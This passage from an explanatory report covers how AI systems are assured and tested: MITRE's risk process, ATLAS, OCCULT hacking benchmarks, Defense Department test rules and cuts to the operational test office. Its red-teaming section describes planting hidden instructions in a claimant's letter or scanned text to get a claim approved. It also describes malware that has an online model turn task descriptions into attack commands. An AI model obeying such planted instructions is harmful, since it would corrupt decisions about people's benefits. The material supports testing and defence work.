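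The last cause has nothing to do with the model, so a benchmark would not reveal it. The agency then ranks the hazards by severity and likelihood. Robbins and colleagues want it to give special weight to the particular job, because a commercial model's general faults may be well known even when its faults in that job are not. For example, a vendor may know how often its model invents facts, but probably not how often it overlooks a spinal injury on page 70 of a faxed file.

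Each important hazard becomes a testable requirement. For example, no more than 1 percent of decisions may be wrong because the summary left out a decisive finding, with two experienced clerks who have read the whole file determining which findings were decisive. "Summaries must be accurate" is too vague. The 1 percent limit is a policy judgment, and before setting it the agency should find out how often clerks miss such findings without the assistant. If they miss them in 2 percent of files, a 1 percent error rate would be an improvement.

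Robbins and colleagues recommend testing the parts separately, then the whole system, then the system with its users, and finally the system in working conditions. Suppose the testers run 1,000 old files through the assistant, and 30 summaries leave out a decisive finding. Clerks working with those summaries catch 10 of the omissions by opening the file. The other 20 lead to wrong decisions, an error rate of 2 percent, so the assistant fails. The agency changes the assistant to cite a page for every finding, and sends files with a lot of handwriting to clerks without a summary. On 1,000 new files, three decisions are wrong, and the assistant passes.

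The agency must also record the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after these fixes. At 10,000 claims a week, three errors per 1,000 would mean about 30 wrong decisions. With so few errors in the test, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 6 to 87 a week. MITRE's engineers can estimate this number, but an official has to decide whether to accept it. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that some people affected by a system may still find the residual risk too high after the process is complete.

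The plan sets out who monitors the assistant after deployment, how people report problems, and which changes require new tests. A new version of the vendor's model should require them. Slow changes are harder to notice, and MITRE (2024) treats *model drift*, a change in a system's performance over time, as inevitable. Suppose the agency rechecks 200 files a month. The sample will contain no errors in about 55 percent of months if the error rate is still 0.3 percent, and in about 13 percent of months if the rate has risen to 1 percent. The agency would therefore need a larger sample, or another warning sign such as a rise in successful appeals.

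### How MITRE has tried the process out

MITRE tested the process in five short pilot studies. They covered a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, an augmented-reality microscope, a biometric system, and a hospital robot that measures patients' vital signs with a camera. Robbins and colleagues describe only the robot in detail.

The team worried most that the robot could mistake one patient for another and put readings in the wrong medical record, or that it could get lost. They redesigned the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely failures at once, and added a separate indoor positioning system to check the robot's location. They then repeated the process and identified 58 risks in the finished design. Tests in simulation, on the robot and with people indicated that these risks were under control.

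The pilot shows that the process can find serious problems early enough to fix them. It is weaker evidence that the process gives an independent verdict, because the MITRE team was developing the robot it assessed. The team also wrote plans for monitoring and for managing changes but didn't carry them out, so the pilot didn't test the last part of the process. No second team assessed the same robot with ordinary safety engineering, so the pilot doesn't show how much MITRE's version adds.

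Another pilot revealed that the designers hadn't properly captured what specialists knew about the work, which limited the validity of the system's answers. MITRE's collection of tests and metrics would probably have missed this problem. The claims assistant could have the same problem if nobody had told its designers that one form cancels another.

MITRE's statements about the state of the field vary. Its web page *AI Assurance* claims that its laboratory "sets the gold standard". A 2024 MITRE paper with the same main title, *AI Assurance*, calls the science and engineering of AI assurance "nascent" and reports significant gaps in applying the available tools quickly. The paper's description fits better with *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, by Ward, Stanley and colleagues at MITRE, which counts more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on the subject but no standard approach.

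### Using ATLAS to plan an attack

The process above is mostly for finding accidents. For deliberate attacks, MITRE maintains a public catalogue called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders break into ordinary computer networks, and groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data. ATLAS covers techniques specific to AI, such as corrupting training data or hiding instructions in text that a model will read. It also lists defenses against particular techniques, and Robbins and colleagues report that more than 100 companies and government organizations have helped shape that list.

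A red team testing the claims assistant would begin by learning how it works and who could plausibly attack it. A claimant can submit documents but can't access the model's weights, so hiding instructions in a doctor's letter is worth trying. Corrupting the training data is worth trying only if the agency retrains the model on submitted claims. The team would then attempt the attacks it has chosen, automating some of them with Arsenal, an add-on that adds ATLAS techniques to Caldera, MITRE's open-source attack software.

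Under MITRE's red teaming guide, the attackers report what they did and how much damage it caused, then work with the system's defenders to improve its protection. For example, if invisible instructions in a scanned letter got a claim approved, the defenders might remove invisible text from scans, and the red team would try again with visible instructions.

The ATLAS catalogue helps testers remember attacks they might otherwise overlook, and it gives teams common names for them. Agencies can't use it to determine how likely an attack is or whether a new one will appear soon. A vendor that claims to have tested against every technique in ATLAS could have made only one weak attempt at each. Because the catalogue is public, outsiders can at least correct and add to it, which they usually can't do with an agency's test report.

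### The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

Agencies kept asking MITRE for one-off assessments of AI systems, so it built a laboratory for them, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab opened at MITRE's headquarters in McLean, Virginia, on March 25, 2024. It has room for 50 people and can connect 4,000 more remotely.

The laboratory tests systems at any stage from an idea to a product already in use, according to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*. Staff can put a system in a simulated workplace, attack it, check it for bias, or watch people use it. One tool records what users do on screen and asks them questions as they work. It could show how often clerks using the claims assistant open the file after reading a summary, which the earlier example depended on. Another tool, SIREN, is a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) for testing applications built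 on language models, such as by checking whether they retrieve the right documents or make things up.

MITRE planned to serve agencies first and private companies later. When its laboratory opened, ExecutiveGov quoted MITRE's promise of "an independent assessment" of AI systems, with benefits processing among the intended uses. An agency that orders an assessment can get a detailed account of what went wrong, but the public descriptions of the pilots are general and too brief for an outside engineer to repeat the tests.

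MITRE also writes methods for testers elsewhere in government. *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues, 2024) describes work for the Pentagon office responsible for developmental testing (testing while a system is still being built). *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) gives the same office a repeatable way to plan a system's tests using evidence about how developers built it. These presentations are public, so other specialists can criticize the methods even if they never see the results.

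### OCCULT and models' hacking ability

MITRE also tests models themselves. Its OCCULT framework measures how much a language model could help with *offensive cyber operations*, meaning attacks on other people's computers. The team began work in spring 2024 because most existing tests were one-off exercises or covered narrow tasks such as hacking puzzles. *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2024) classifies each test by the hacking skill it covers, how much reasoning it needs, and the role the model plays, such as answering an attacker's questions or helping direct an operation.

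They built three sets of tests:

| Test | What the model does | How MITRE scores it |
|---|---|---|
| TACTL | Answers multiple-choice questions about an attack scenario | Share of correct answers |
| BloodHound Equivalency | Searches the records of an invented network for accounts and computers an attacker would want | Overlap with what BloodHound, a standard mapping tool, finds |
| CyberLayer | Carries out an attack in a simulated network | Includes the number of actions it needs |

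The details of TACTL questions change each time, so a model can't repeat memorized answers. One scenario covers 46 techniques from ATT&CK, which lets MITRE see where models are weak. In the 2024 results, models answered about 70 percent of questions correctly but did badly on brute-force attacks, in which an intruder guesses passwords repeatedly. CyberLayer gives a model more than 60 actions based on real tools. In one test, the model had to move from one computer to another, and MITRE ran each model 15 times without guidance.

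Scores were higher by February 2025, when *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was the first to answer more than 90 percent of the TACTL questions correctly. On a set of 183 questions, it scored 91.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.2 percent, according to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*. The Llama and Mixtral models also did markedly better in CyberLayer than earlier models.

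The multiple-choice scores are the least informative of these results. DeepSeek-R1 missed only 15 questions, so a far more capable model could gain at most 8 percentage points. A model that can pick the right command from a list may also not know what to do when an unfamiliar network returns an error message. CyberLayer tests this better because the model has to act and then respond to the results. But other researchers need access to MITRE's simulator to repeat the work. In August 2025, team members said they planned to share more of their tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*.

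In the same interview they discussed LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported that July. It contained plain-language descriptions of its tasks and sent them to an Alibaba model online, which turned them into commands. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE called the operation fairly primitive because people had scripted all the important decisions, and said his team had already built a nearly identical prototype. OCCULT's designers had therefore anticipated at least one way attackers were using models.

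OCCULT's published scores date from 2025, and an agency that relied on them now would badly underestimate current models. RAND once found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks, and that they almost never completed the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. That same month, Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose skill at finding software flaws got the NSA involved.

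A model that covers more attack techniques isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic (2026), classifies real attacks that used AI by their ATT&CK techniques. Its results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or variety of methods shows how much risk that attacker poses. A model that covers all 46 techniques in MITRE's scenario might be less useful to a criminal than one that performs three of them reliably, for hours at a time, against thousands of companies.

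MITRE paid for its OCCULT framework from its own research program. No agency had to order the work, so sponsors had less opportunity to shape it, although MITRE depends on agency contracts for most of its other work. The published paper describes the framework and names the models tested, so OCCULT is among the easiest of MITRE's AI evaluations for outsiders to examine.

### The AI centers with NIST

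On December 22, 2025, NIST announced two AI centers that MITRE would operate, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from cyberattacks. NIST is investing $20 million in them, twice CAISI's annual budget.

NIST and MITRE's two AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for cybersecurity, mainly do development work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity* noted that the announcement mentioned technology evaluations, but MITRE's own account (2025) emphasized getting AI into use. By August 2026, the manufacturing center had started a project that aims to use AI to increase production capacity for civilian and military drones tenfold in two years. The cybersecurity center is meant to speed up the development and adoption of AI agents that detect and remediate cyberattacks.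 NIST describes both efforts as two-year sprints toward results that industry can deploy.

This could complicate MITRE's position as a tester. If a water company asked MITRE to compare three cyberdefense agents, and one of them had grown out of the NIST center, MITRE would have much the same conflict of interest as a national laboratory that tests its research partner's model.

It is also unclear how far the FFRDC rules protect against this. The government's February 2026 list doesn't include either center as a separate FFRDC. Both build on the cybersecurity FFRDC that MITRE runs for NIST, so that FFRDC's contract may require them to be free of conflicts of interest, but a customer would have to check.

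### The Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory

Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute, in Pittsburgh, for the Defense Department. The institute's AI work is mostly writing methods and helping people deal with security flaws. Since 1988, its coordination center has collected reports of software vulnerabilities, passed them to the companies responsible and published notes about them. The center now handles flaws in AI products as well, and in 2023 the institute set up a response team for AI security incidents. This work concerns systems already in use, and the published notes let vendors and other researchers check the findings.

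The institute also worked with the Army's AI center to develop MLTE, an open-source process and set of tools for testing machine-learning models. Developers and the people who will use a model first agree on what it must do. They then test it against those requirements, initially by itself and later as part of the larger system, and collect the evidence in a report. MLTE closely resembles MITRE's process, but an outside team can download MLTE and try it on its own model.

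In 2024, staff of the institute and OpenAI jointly recommended ways to evaluate language models on cybersecurity tasks. They argued that tests of factual knowledge aren't enough and that evaluators need realistic, practical tasks. By that standard, CyberLayer is a better test than TACTL. The advice is sensible, though OpenAI helped write guidance that others might use to judge its models.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, another Defense Department FFRDC, which does more hands-on engineering. Its open-source Responsible AI Toolbox helps developers test how well a model copes with altered inputs and investigate why it responded as it did. An altered input might be a photograph with small changes to its pixels. The laboratory has also worked on common software formats for the Defense Department, so that one team's test can run on another team's models and data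 without a rewrite.

Publishing the code lets outsiders find mistakes in the tools, but it doesn't show them how a particular military system performed. A team could use Lincoln Laboratory's software correctly on poorly chosen photographs, and only someone with access to the photographs and the results would know. The same limit applies to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon on operational testing. It would matter more if Congress made any of these centers an official assessor of AI models.

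## How the Defense Department tests the AI it buys

FFRDC staff help write the Defense Department's methods for testing AI, but vendors and military test organizations run most of the tests. The department has long tested new equipment in stages, under different organizations, and it uses the same stages for AI. For example, an airbase might buy software to watch its cameras and radar for hostile drones. When the software detects one, it alerts an airman, who decides whether to shoot.

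| Stage | Who runs it | What happens to the drone software |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor testing | The company | Engineers try it on images they kept out of its training |
| Developmental testing | The program office that is buying it, often with a service test center | Testers connect it to the base's cameras and check it against the contract |
| Operational testing | The service's operational test agency | Ordinary airmen use it at night, in rain and against pilots who try to hide their drones |
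| Fielding decision | A senior acquisition official | The official weighs the test reports against cost and urgency |
| Monitoring | The program office and users, with help from testers | They record misses and false alarms, and decide when to test again |

The Air Force Test Center does much of the Air Force's developmental testing, which is meant to find faults while engineers can still fix them. The service set up the center in 1951, partly to reduce accidents with new aircraft, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). A separate Air Force agency does the operational testing, which checks whether a unit can do its job with the system. Drone software might meet every requirement in the contract and still fail with real users, for instance because it raised 40 false alarms a night and the airmen muted it.

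Three Pentagon offices supervise this work. The undersecretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. The operational test office, which has some legal independence from the officials who buy weapons, approves test plans for the largest programs and others under its oversight. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance on testing AI and works with the other two on shared tools. The CDAO also deploys AI across the department, so it has an interest in how quickly testing goes.

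### The testing manual and guidebooks

The department's instructions and manuals set out what AI testers must do, while its guidebooks advise them on how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center for cybersecurity. The main binding text for operational testing of AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on the same day as its parent instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

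The manual's most useful rule is that the government's testers must have an independent set of examples that the developers never see, for the same reason that Scale kept its chemistry questions private. Developers use one set to train a model and another to adjust it, and they share a third set with the testers. The independent set may not repeat any example from those three. It must resemble real operations and include conditions that were missing from the training data.

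Testers also need to know how the company built the model, which is harder for the government to find out than for a company testing its own product. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research are inadequate for defense programs because one organization develops the system and another tests it. Under the manual, testers try to solve this through the contract by helping the program manager negotiate access to the training data, the model's parameters and the training methods.

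Testers then test the model as part of the whole system and with its users. They check whether an operator can predict what the system will do and react when it behaves unexpectedly. They also attack it, for example by corrupting its data or altering its inputs. Before the system goes into use, the program must have a monitoring plan that identifies which kinds of change may require new tests. The testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

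As issued in December 2024, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test methods for them mature. It would therefore cover software that recognizes drones in pictures but not a chatbot that drafts the base's defense plan.

Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover the earlier stage of testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February 2025. A companion for autonomous systems followed in September, with advice on continuous testing and on *runtime assurance*, in which a simpler program monitors the AI and intervenes if the AI exceeds set limits.

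Speakers from MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses explained the guidance to the department's workforce in a 2025 Defense Acquisition University webinar, *DTE&A’s Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems*.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, 3000.09, sets additional rules for weapons. It covers *autonomous* weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person, and *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Both must pass realistic developmental and operational tests, whichever purchasing route the program takes.

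The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it is robust enough to minimize failures and their consequences. They must provide the same confidence that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input.

Scharre (2023), who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that under the previous version testers had to "ensure" these things, and he calls the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, since no practical number of tests could guarantee that a weapon will work as intended. But the directive doesn't set a numerical threshold for sufficient confidence, so each program has to argue for its own.

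Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first decision and the head of acquisition for the second. Small changes to the airbase's system would alter whether it needs this review:

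| Version of the system | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| An airman selects every target | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| The software selects and shoots down drones attacking the base in large numbers, while an airman supervises | No, because of an exemption for local defense |
| An aircraft carries the software and uses it to find and attack vehicles far from the base | Yes, twice |
| A reviewed system gets an algorithm so different that it falls outside the original approval | Yes, twice more |

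The exempt versions still need testing. Applying the last row takes considerable judgment, because someone has to decide whether a routine software update has changed the weapon enough to reopen the review.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is in practice. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense noted that there may have been no weapons that met the criteria, or any that did may have received waivers. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that by August 2023 a senior official said the department had started reviews under the new version, but officials wouldn't discuss particular weapons.

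### Why AI is harder to test

Engineers can usually specify what a conventional part must do. An aircraft's landing gear might have to lock within ten seconds at 40 degrees below zero, and a tester can check that in an afternoon. But nobody can list every image in which an airbase's software should detect a drone. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems. Testers have to sample situations instead, and they can easily miss one that matters.

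Experimental Air Force software learned to recognize missiles from images that one sensor took at a slant. The Air Force then tested it on images from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. The software was right only about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence scores suggested about 90 percent, which would have misled an operator who trusted them. Major General Daniel Simpson described the results at a conference in December 2021, according to Defense One.

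Maven, which the military has used in operations to find objects in satellite and drone images, had similar trouble with weather. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent. Testers working in a desert would not have found this drop, and an average over all weather would have hidden most of it. Maven could still be useful because it could search far more images than people could, and soldiers checked what it found.

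Testers can also misjudge how useful a system is if they rely on technical scores. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, recommends revising the measures during testing because a model's technical performance may not match its performance in operations. At the airbase, giving the airmen five more seconds to respond might be worth more than improving the detection rate from 98 to 99 percent.

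### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the Air Force wants to be 95 percent confident that the drone software misses fewer than 1 percent of drones. Testers fly drones at the base and count the misses. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of detecting every drone in *n* independent flights would be 0.99ⁿ. The testers need enough flights to bring that chance below 5 percent:

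n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 flights without a miss, the same number as in Kaur's calculation for red teaming. Allowing one miss raises the number to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. They must choose the number of flights beforehand, because a team that adds flights whenever it sees a miss will eventually pass some software that should have failed.

Good software would often fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a miss. Even at 0.1 percent, it would fail about one time in four. A vendor that is confident in its product should prefer a longer test that allows some misses.

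Flying the same drone 299 times on clear mornings provides much less evidence than 299 varied flights would, and none about how the drone performs in snow. Testing many wordings of one attack is similarly limited. Varying the flights makes them slower and more expensive. CNAS suggests adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose different risks to human life than those of crewed systems. This could make some live trials cheaper.

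At ten flights a day, the 299 flights take a month. If the vendor then updates the model, the result no longer applies to the software on the base. The new version may well be better overall, but it could be worse at detecting one type of drone.

The testers may not have to start over. They could play 10,000 recordings from the base to both versions. If the recordings are a fair sample and the two versions agree on every recording, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the versions differ in less than 0.03 percent of cases. Adding this to the first result, they can be at least 90 percent confident that the new version misses less than 1.03 percent of drones. The confidence drops because either conclusion could be wrong. If the versions disagree on dozens of recordings, the testers need new flights. They also need new trials with airmen if the update changes the alerts, since a recording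 can't show how people will respond.

### The 2026 strategy and Congress

The department now wants updates much faster than this kind of testing allows. Its January 2026 AI strategy, issued under the name Department of War (2026), directs the CDAO to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release and makes vendors' ability to meet this schedule a primary criterion in future purchases. In the strategy, the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

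It also names testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers in areas including testing "are now treated as operational risks".

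The board can't cancel the operational tests that the law requires for major programs. But the AI testing manual and directive 3000.09 are largely department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive many of their requirements. The strategy doesn't say whether the board is meant to do so.

It is reasonable to argue for moving faster, because old models have faults too and soldiers who use a new one every day will find problems that no tester thought of. The strategy relies on getting this feedback from users "within days not years". That could work well for software that drafts supply requests, because a clerk can correct a bad draft, but it is a poor way to discover that a weapon mistakes ambulances for trucks.

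The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the department 90 days to update directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on September 3, but no updated directive appears to be public. The memorandum calls for both rapid deployment and rigorous testing but gives no guidance for when the two conflict. It also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and asked for plans for an AI test range if money is available.

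Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline a week after the memorandum. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could shorten testing and lead to friendly-fire deaths or the deaths of civilians in allied countries. He also warned that an adversary might trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces.

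Congress has mostly responded by asking for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of changing directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that committee versions of the 2026 act included teams to assess AI models. The final act required the department to form a cross-functional team for this purpose and to develop a common framework for the assessments, which could make results from different programs comparable.

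The organizations that do the testing may also change. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that the office in charge of unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, and that a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Under either plan, the people who test a drone may belong to the organization that will use it.

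### Chat models and GenAI.mil

The test sequence works least well for general-purpose chat models. The airbase's software has one job, so testers can agree on what counts as a miss. But one officer might use a chat model to summarize travel rules and another to compare intelligence reports, and the model may be good at the first task and bad at the second. When the department buys the model as a service, the vendor also keeps the weights and can change the model between tests, as is usual with closed models.

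The department has nevertheless made such models available to almost all its personnel. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its workforce of 3 million, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy issued the next month extends this access to all classification levels. Annett and Giordano also describe plans to put Grok, xAI's model, on classified and unclassified networks.

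The strategy orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which it mainly means freedom from ideological tuning, and metrics for how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect their missions. It reports no test results for the models on GenAI.mil and sets no minimum accuracy for any task. The usage figures will be easy to collect but could be misleading, since people may use a model heavily because it answers quickly and sounds confident, even if it often gets the travel rules wrong.

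An earlier CDAO test was more informative. The office announced in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tried three language models for possible use in military medicine. They worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, and used the models to summarize clinical notes and as chatbots to answer medical questions. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

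As with any red teaming, the 800 findings aren't an error rate, and some may be minor or duplicates. The project's strength was testing AI on particular jobs with people who could recognize a dangerous answer. The CDAO planned to use the findings to build benchmarks for medical AI, which testers could rerun whenever a vendor changed its model. People will ask about many other subjects on GenAI.mil, and most of those would need their own specialists and tests.

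## Whether Defense Department testers are independent of the buyers

Most defense testing involves a conflict of interest like the CDAO's, because the department that tests a system also wants to use it. The Air Force writes the requirement for the airbase's drone software, pays the vendor, tests the product and decides when to use it. The program manager has promised delivery by a certain date, and the testers' superiors may want the software even sooner.

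This can affect the results even when everyone is honest. Suppose the software detects 57 of 60 test drones, and all three misses occur in the six flights in rain. The program manager can truthfully report a detection rate of 95 percent. A tester with no stake in the date might report that the software missed half the drones in rain, and that six flights are too few to tell whether the true miss rate in rain is closer to 15 percent or 85 percent.

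The testers' independence depends mostly on two laws, sections 139 and 4171 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own testing policies but not statutes.

### The operational test office's legal position

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 after a series of scandals. One of them concerned the Sergeant York, an air defense gun that failed tests, according to a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Section 139, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, gives the office's director unusual protection for an official inside the department:

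- The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and must give Congress the reasons for removing one.
- The director can take views straight to the secretary or deputy secretary without anyone else's approval.
- The director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition.
- They can see any department records they consider necessary, and can send observers to any operational test.
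- The director sends an annual report to Congress at the same time as to the secretary, and must answer congressional requests for information.

An FFRDC has much weaker protection because it owes full disclosure only to its sponsor. If MITRE's engineers found that the drone software failed in rain, they would normally tell the agency that hired them, while the director can put the same finding in a report to Congress.

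The office's independence is weakest on money and staff. The secretary can't remove the director, but he controls the office's budget request and, as events in 2025 showed, the size of its staff. The law already required "sufficient professional staff" then but didn't define "sufficient".

The director's authority is also strongest over major defense acquisition programs, most of which are very expensive. Software for one airbase would probably not qualify, although section 139 lets the director designate a smaller program as major.

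### Limits on the system's contractors

Section 4171 bars people who worked on a system for its contractor from running its operational test. A contractor that helped develop or build the system generally can't advise on the test either, unless the government issues a written waiver that ensures impartiality. The inspector general reviews these waivers, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces federal law.

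These limits are easier to apply to a tank than to a model that the department buys as a service. Soldiers can operate a tank without the manufacturer's engineers, but a vendor that hosts a model has to keep it running throughout the test.

A test that consists only of computer modeling, simulation or document review doesn't count as operational testing under section 4171. Running the updated drone software on 10,000 recordings might therefore be a sensible check, but it probably couldn't replace a required operational test.

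According to CounselStack, the law also bars a major program from going beyond low-rate production (an early small batch) until it has completed initial operational testing. This is a strong restraint on aircraft, since a small batch can equip only a few units, but a weak one on software, because the Air Force could copy a single version to every base overnight. If the department uses a system before testing is finished, Section 4171 requires the director to report on it as soon as possible.

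The program being tested pays for the test, so its manager has a reason to want a short one. However, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the operational test plans of major programs.

### What the Institute for Defense Analyses does

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) supports the operational test office through its Systems and Analyses Center, an FFRDC. IDA's staff provide analysis and manage the department's raw test data. A 2025 amendment, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, lists work an FFRDC may do for the director, including planning and monitoring tests, collecting and analyzing data, and drafting reports.

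In the airbase example, an IDA analyst could notice before testing that the plan had only six flights in rain. After testing, she could examine the raw data instead of relying on the program manager's average, and compare the misses with those of other systems the department had tested.

The office could hire its own analysts, but it would have to compete with private firms for them. Test officials in several military services told GAO that government pay makes it hard to recruit people with digital skills. Ordinary consultants are another option, but many also work for weapons companies, and section 4171 would rule out some of those. IDA is a nonprofit that does not sell weapons.

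IDA is still not independent of the department, which pays for its work. The 2025 amendment also allows the FFRDC's staff to give program offices technical help, and it doesn't require separate teams for helping and evaluating. If the same analysts helped the Air Force improve the drone software and then drafted the director's report on it, they would be judging their own advice.

### The May 2025 order

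On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered immediate cuts to the operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) set these limits:

- 30 civilian positions, with no more than one senior executive;
- 15 military personnel;
- no contractor staff after seven days, although the office could request some again after 60 days, subject to the deputy secretary's review.

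Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He assigned the job of ending contractor support to the undersecretary for acquisition, one of the officials from whom the test office is supposed to be independent.

The order gives no earlier staffing figures, and other sources disagree about them. A defense official counted 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Warren's letter cites a GAO count of 126 authorized civilian positions, some of which may have been vacant. But the breakdown by team in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89:

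| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defense officials said the order could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the department would have to rely on biased sources that had approved half-finished weapons before.

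*After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) defends the order as a chance to make testing more agile and return the office to its core legal duties. These are reasonable aims, but the department hasn't published the internal review, so outsiders can't check which functions were redundant. In October 2025, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) complained that the department had supplied no study to justify the cuts or the savings. She and other members of Congress were still asking for one in August 2026.

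Congress responded in December 2025 by amending section 139. The secretary must now request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and must ensure that the director can afford FFRDC support. But another amendment in the same act requires the director to ensure that operational testing "supports" the objectives of the defense acquisition system. A program manager could cite this requirement to oppose a test that would delay delivery, though the director could fairly reply that those objectives include buying weapons that work.

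### What the auditors found

GAO reported in June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff responsible for individual programs told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A halt in work under a support contract disrupted their access to IDA's test data for about two months. They also had less of the secure office space needed for classified work, and the office had lost the senior deputies who could deal with military leaders on more equal terms.

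The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. In August 2025, the test office dropped 94 programs that Warren's office valued at at least $74.5 billion. Some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, so not every removal reduced scrutiny. The office removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

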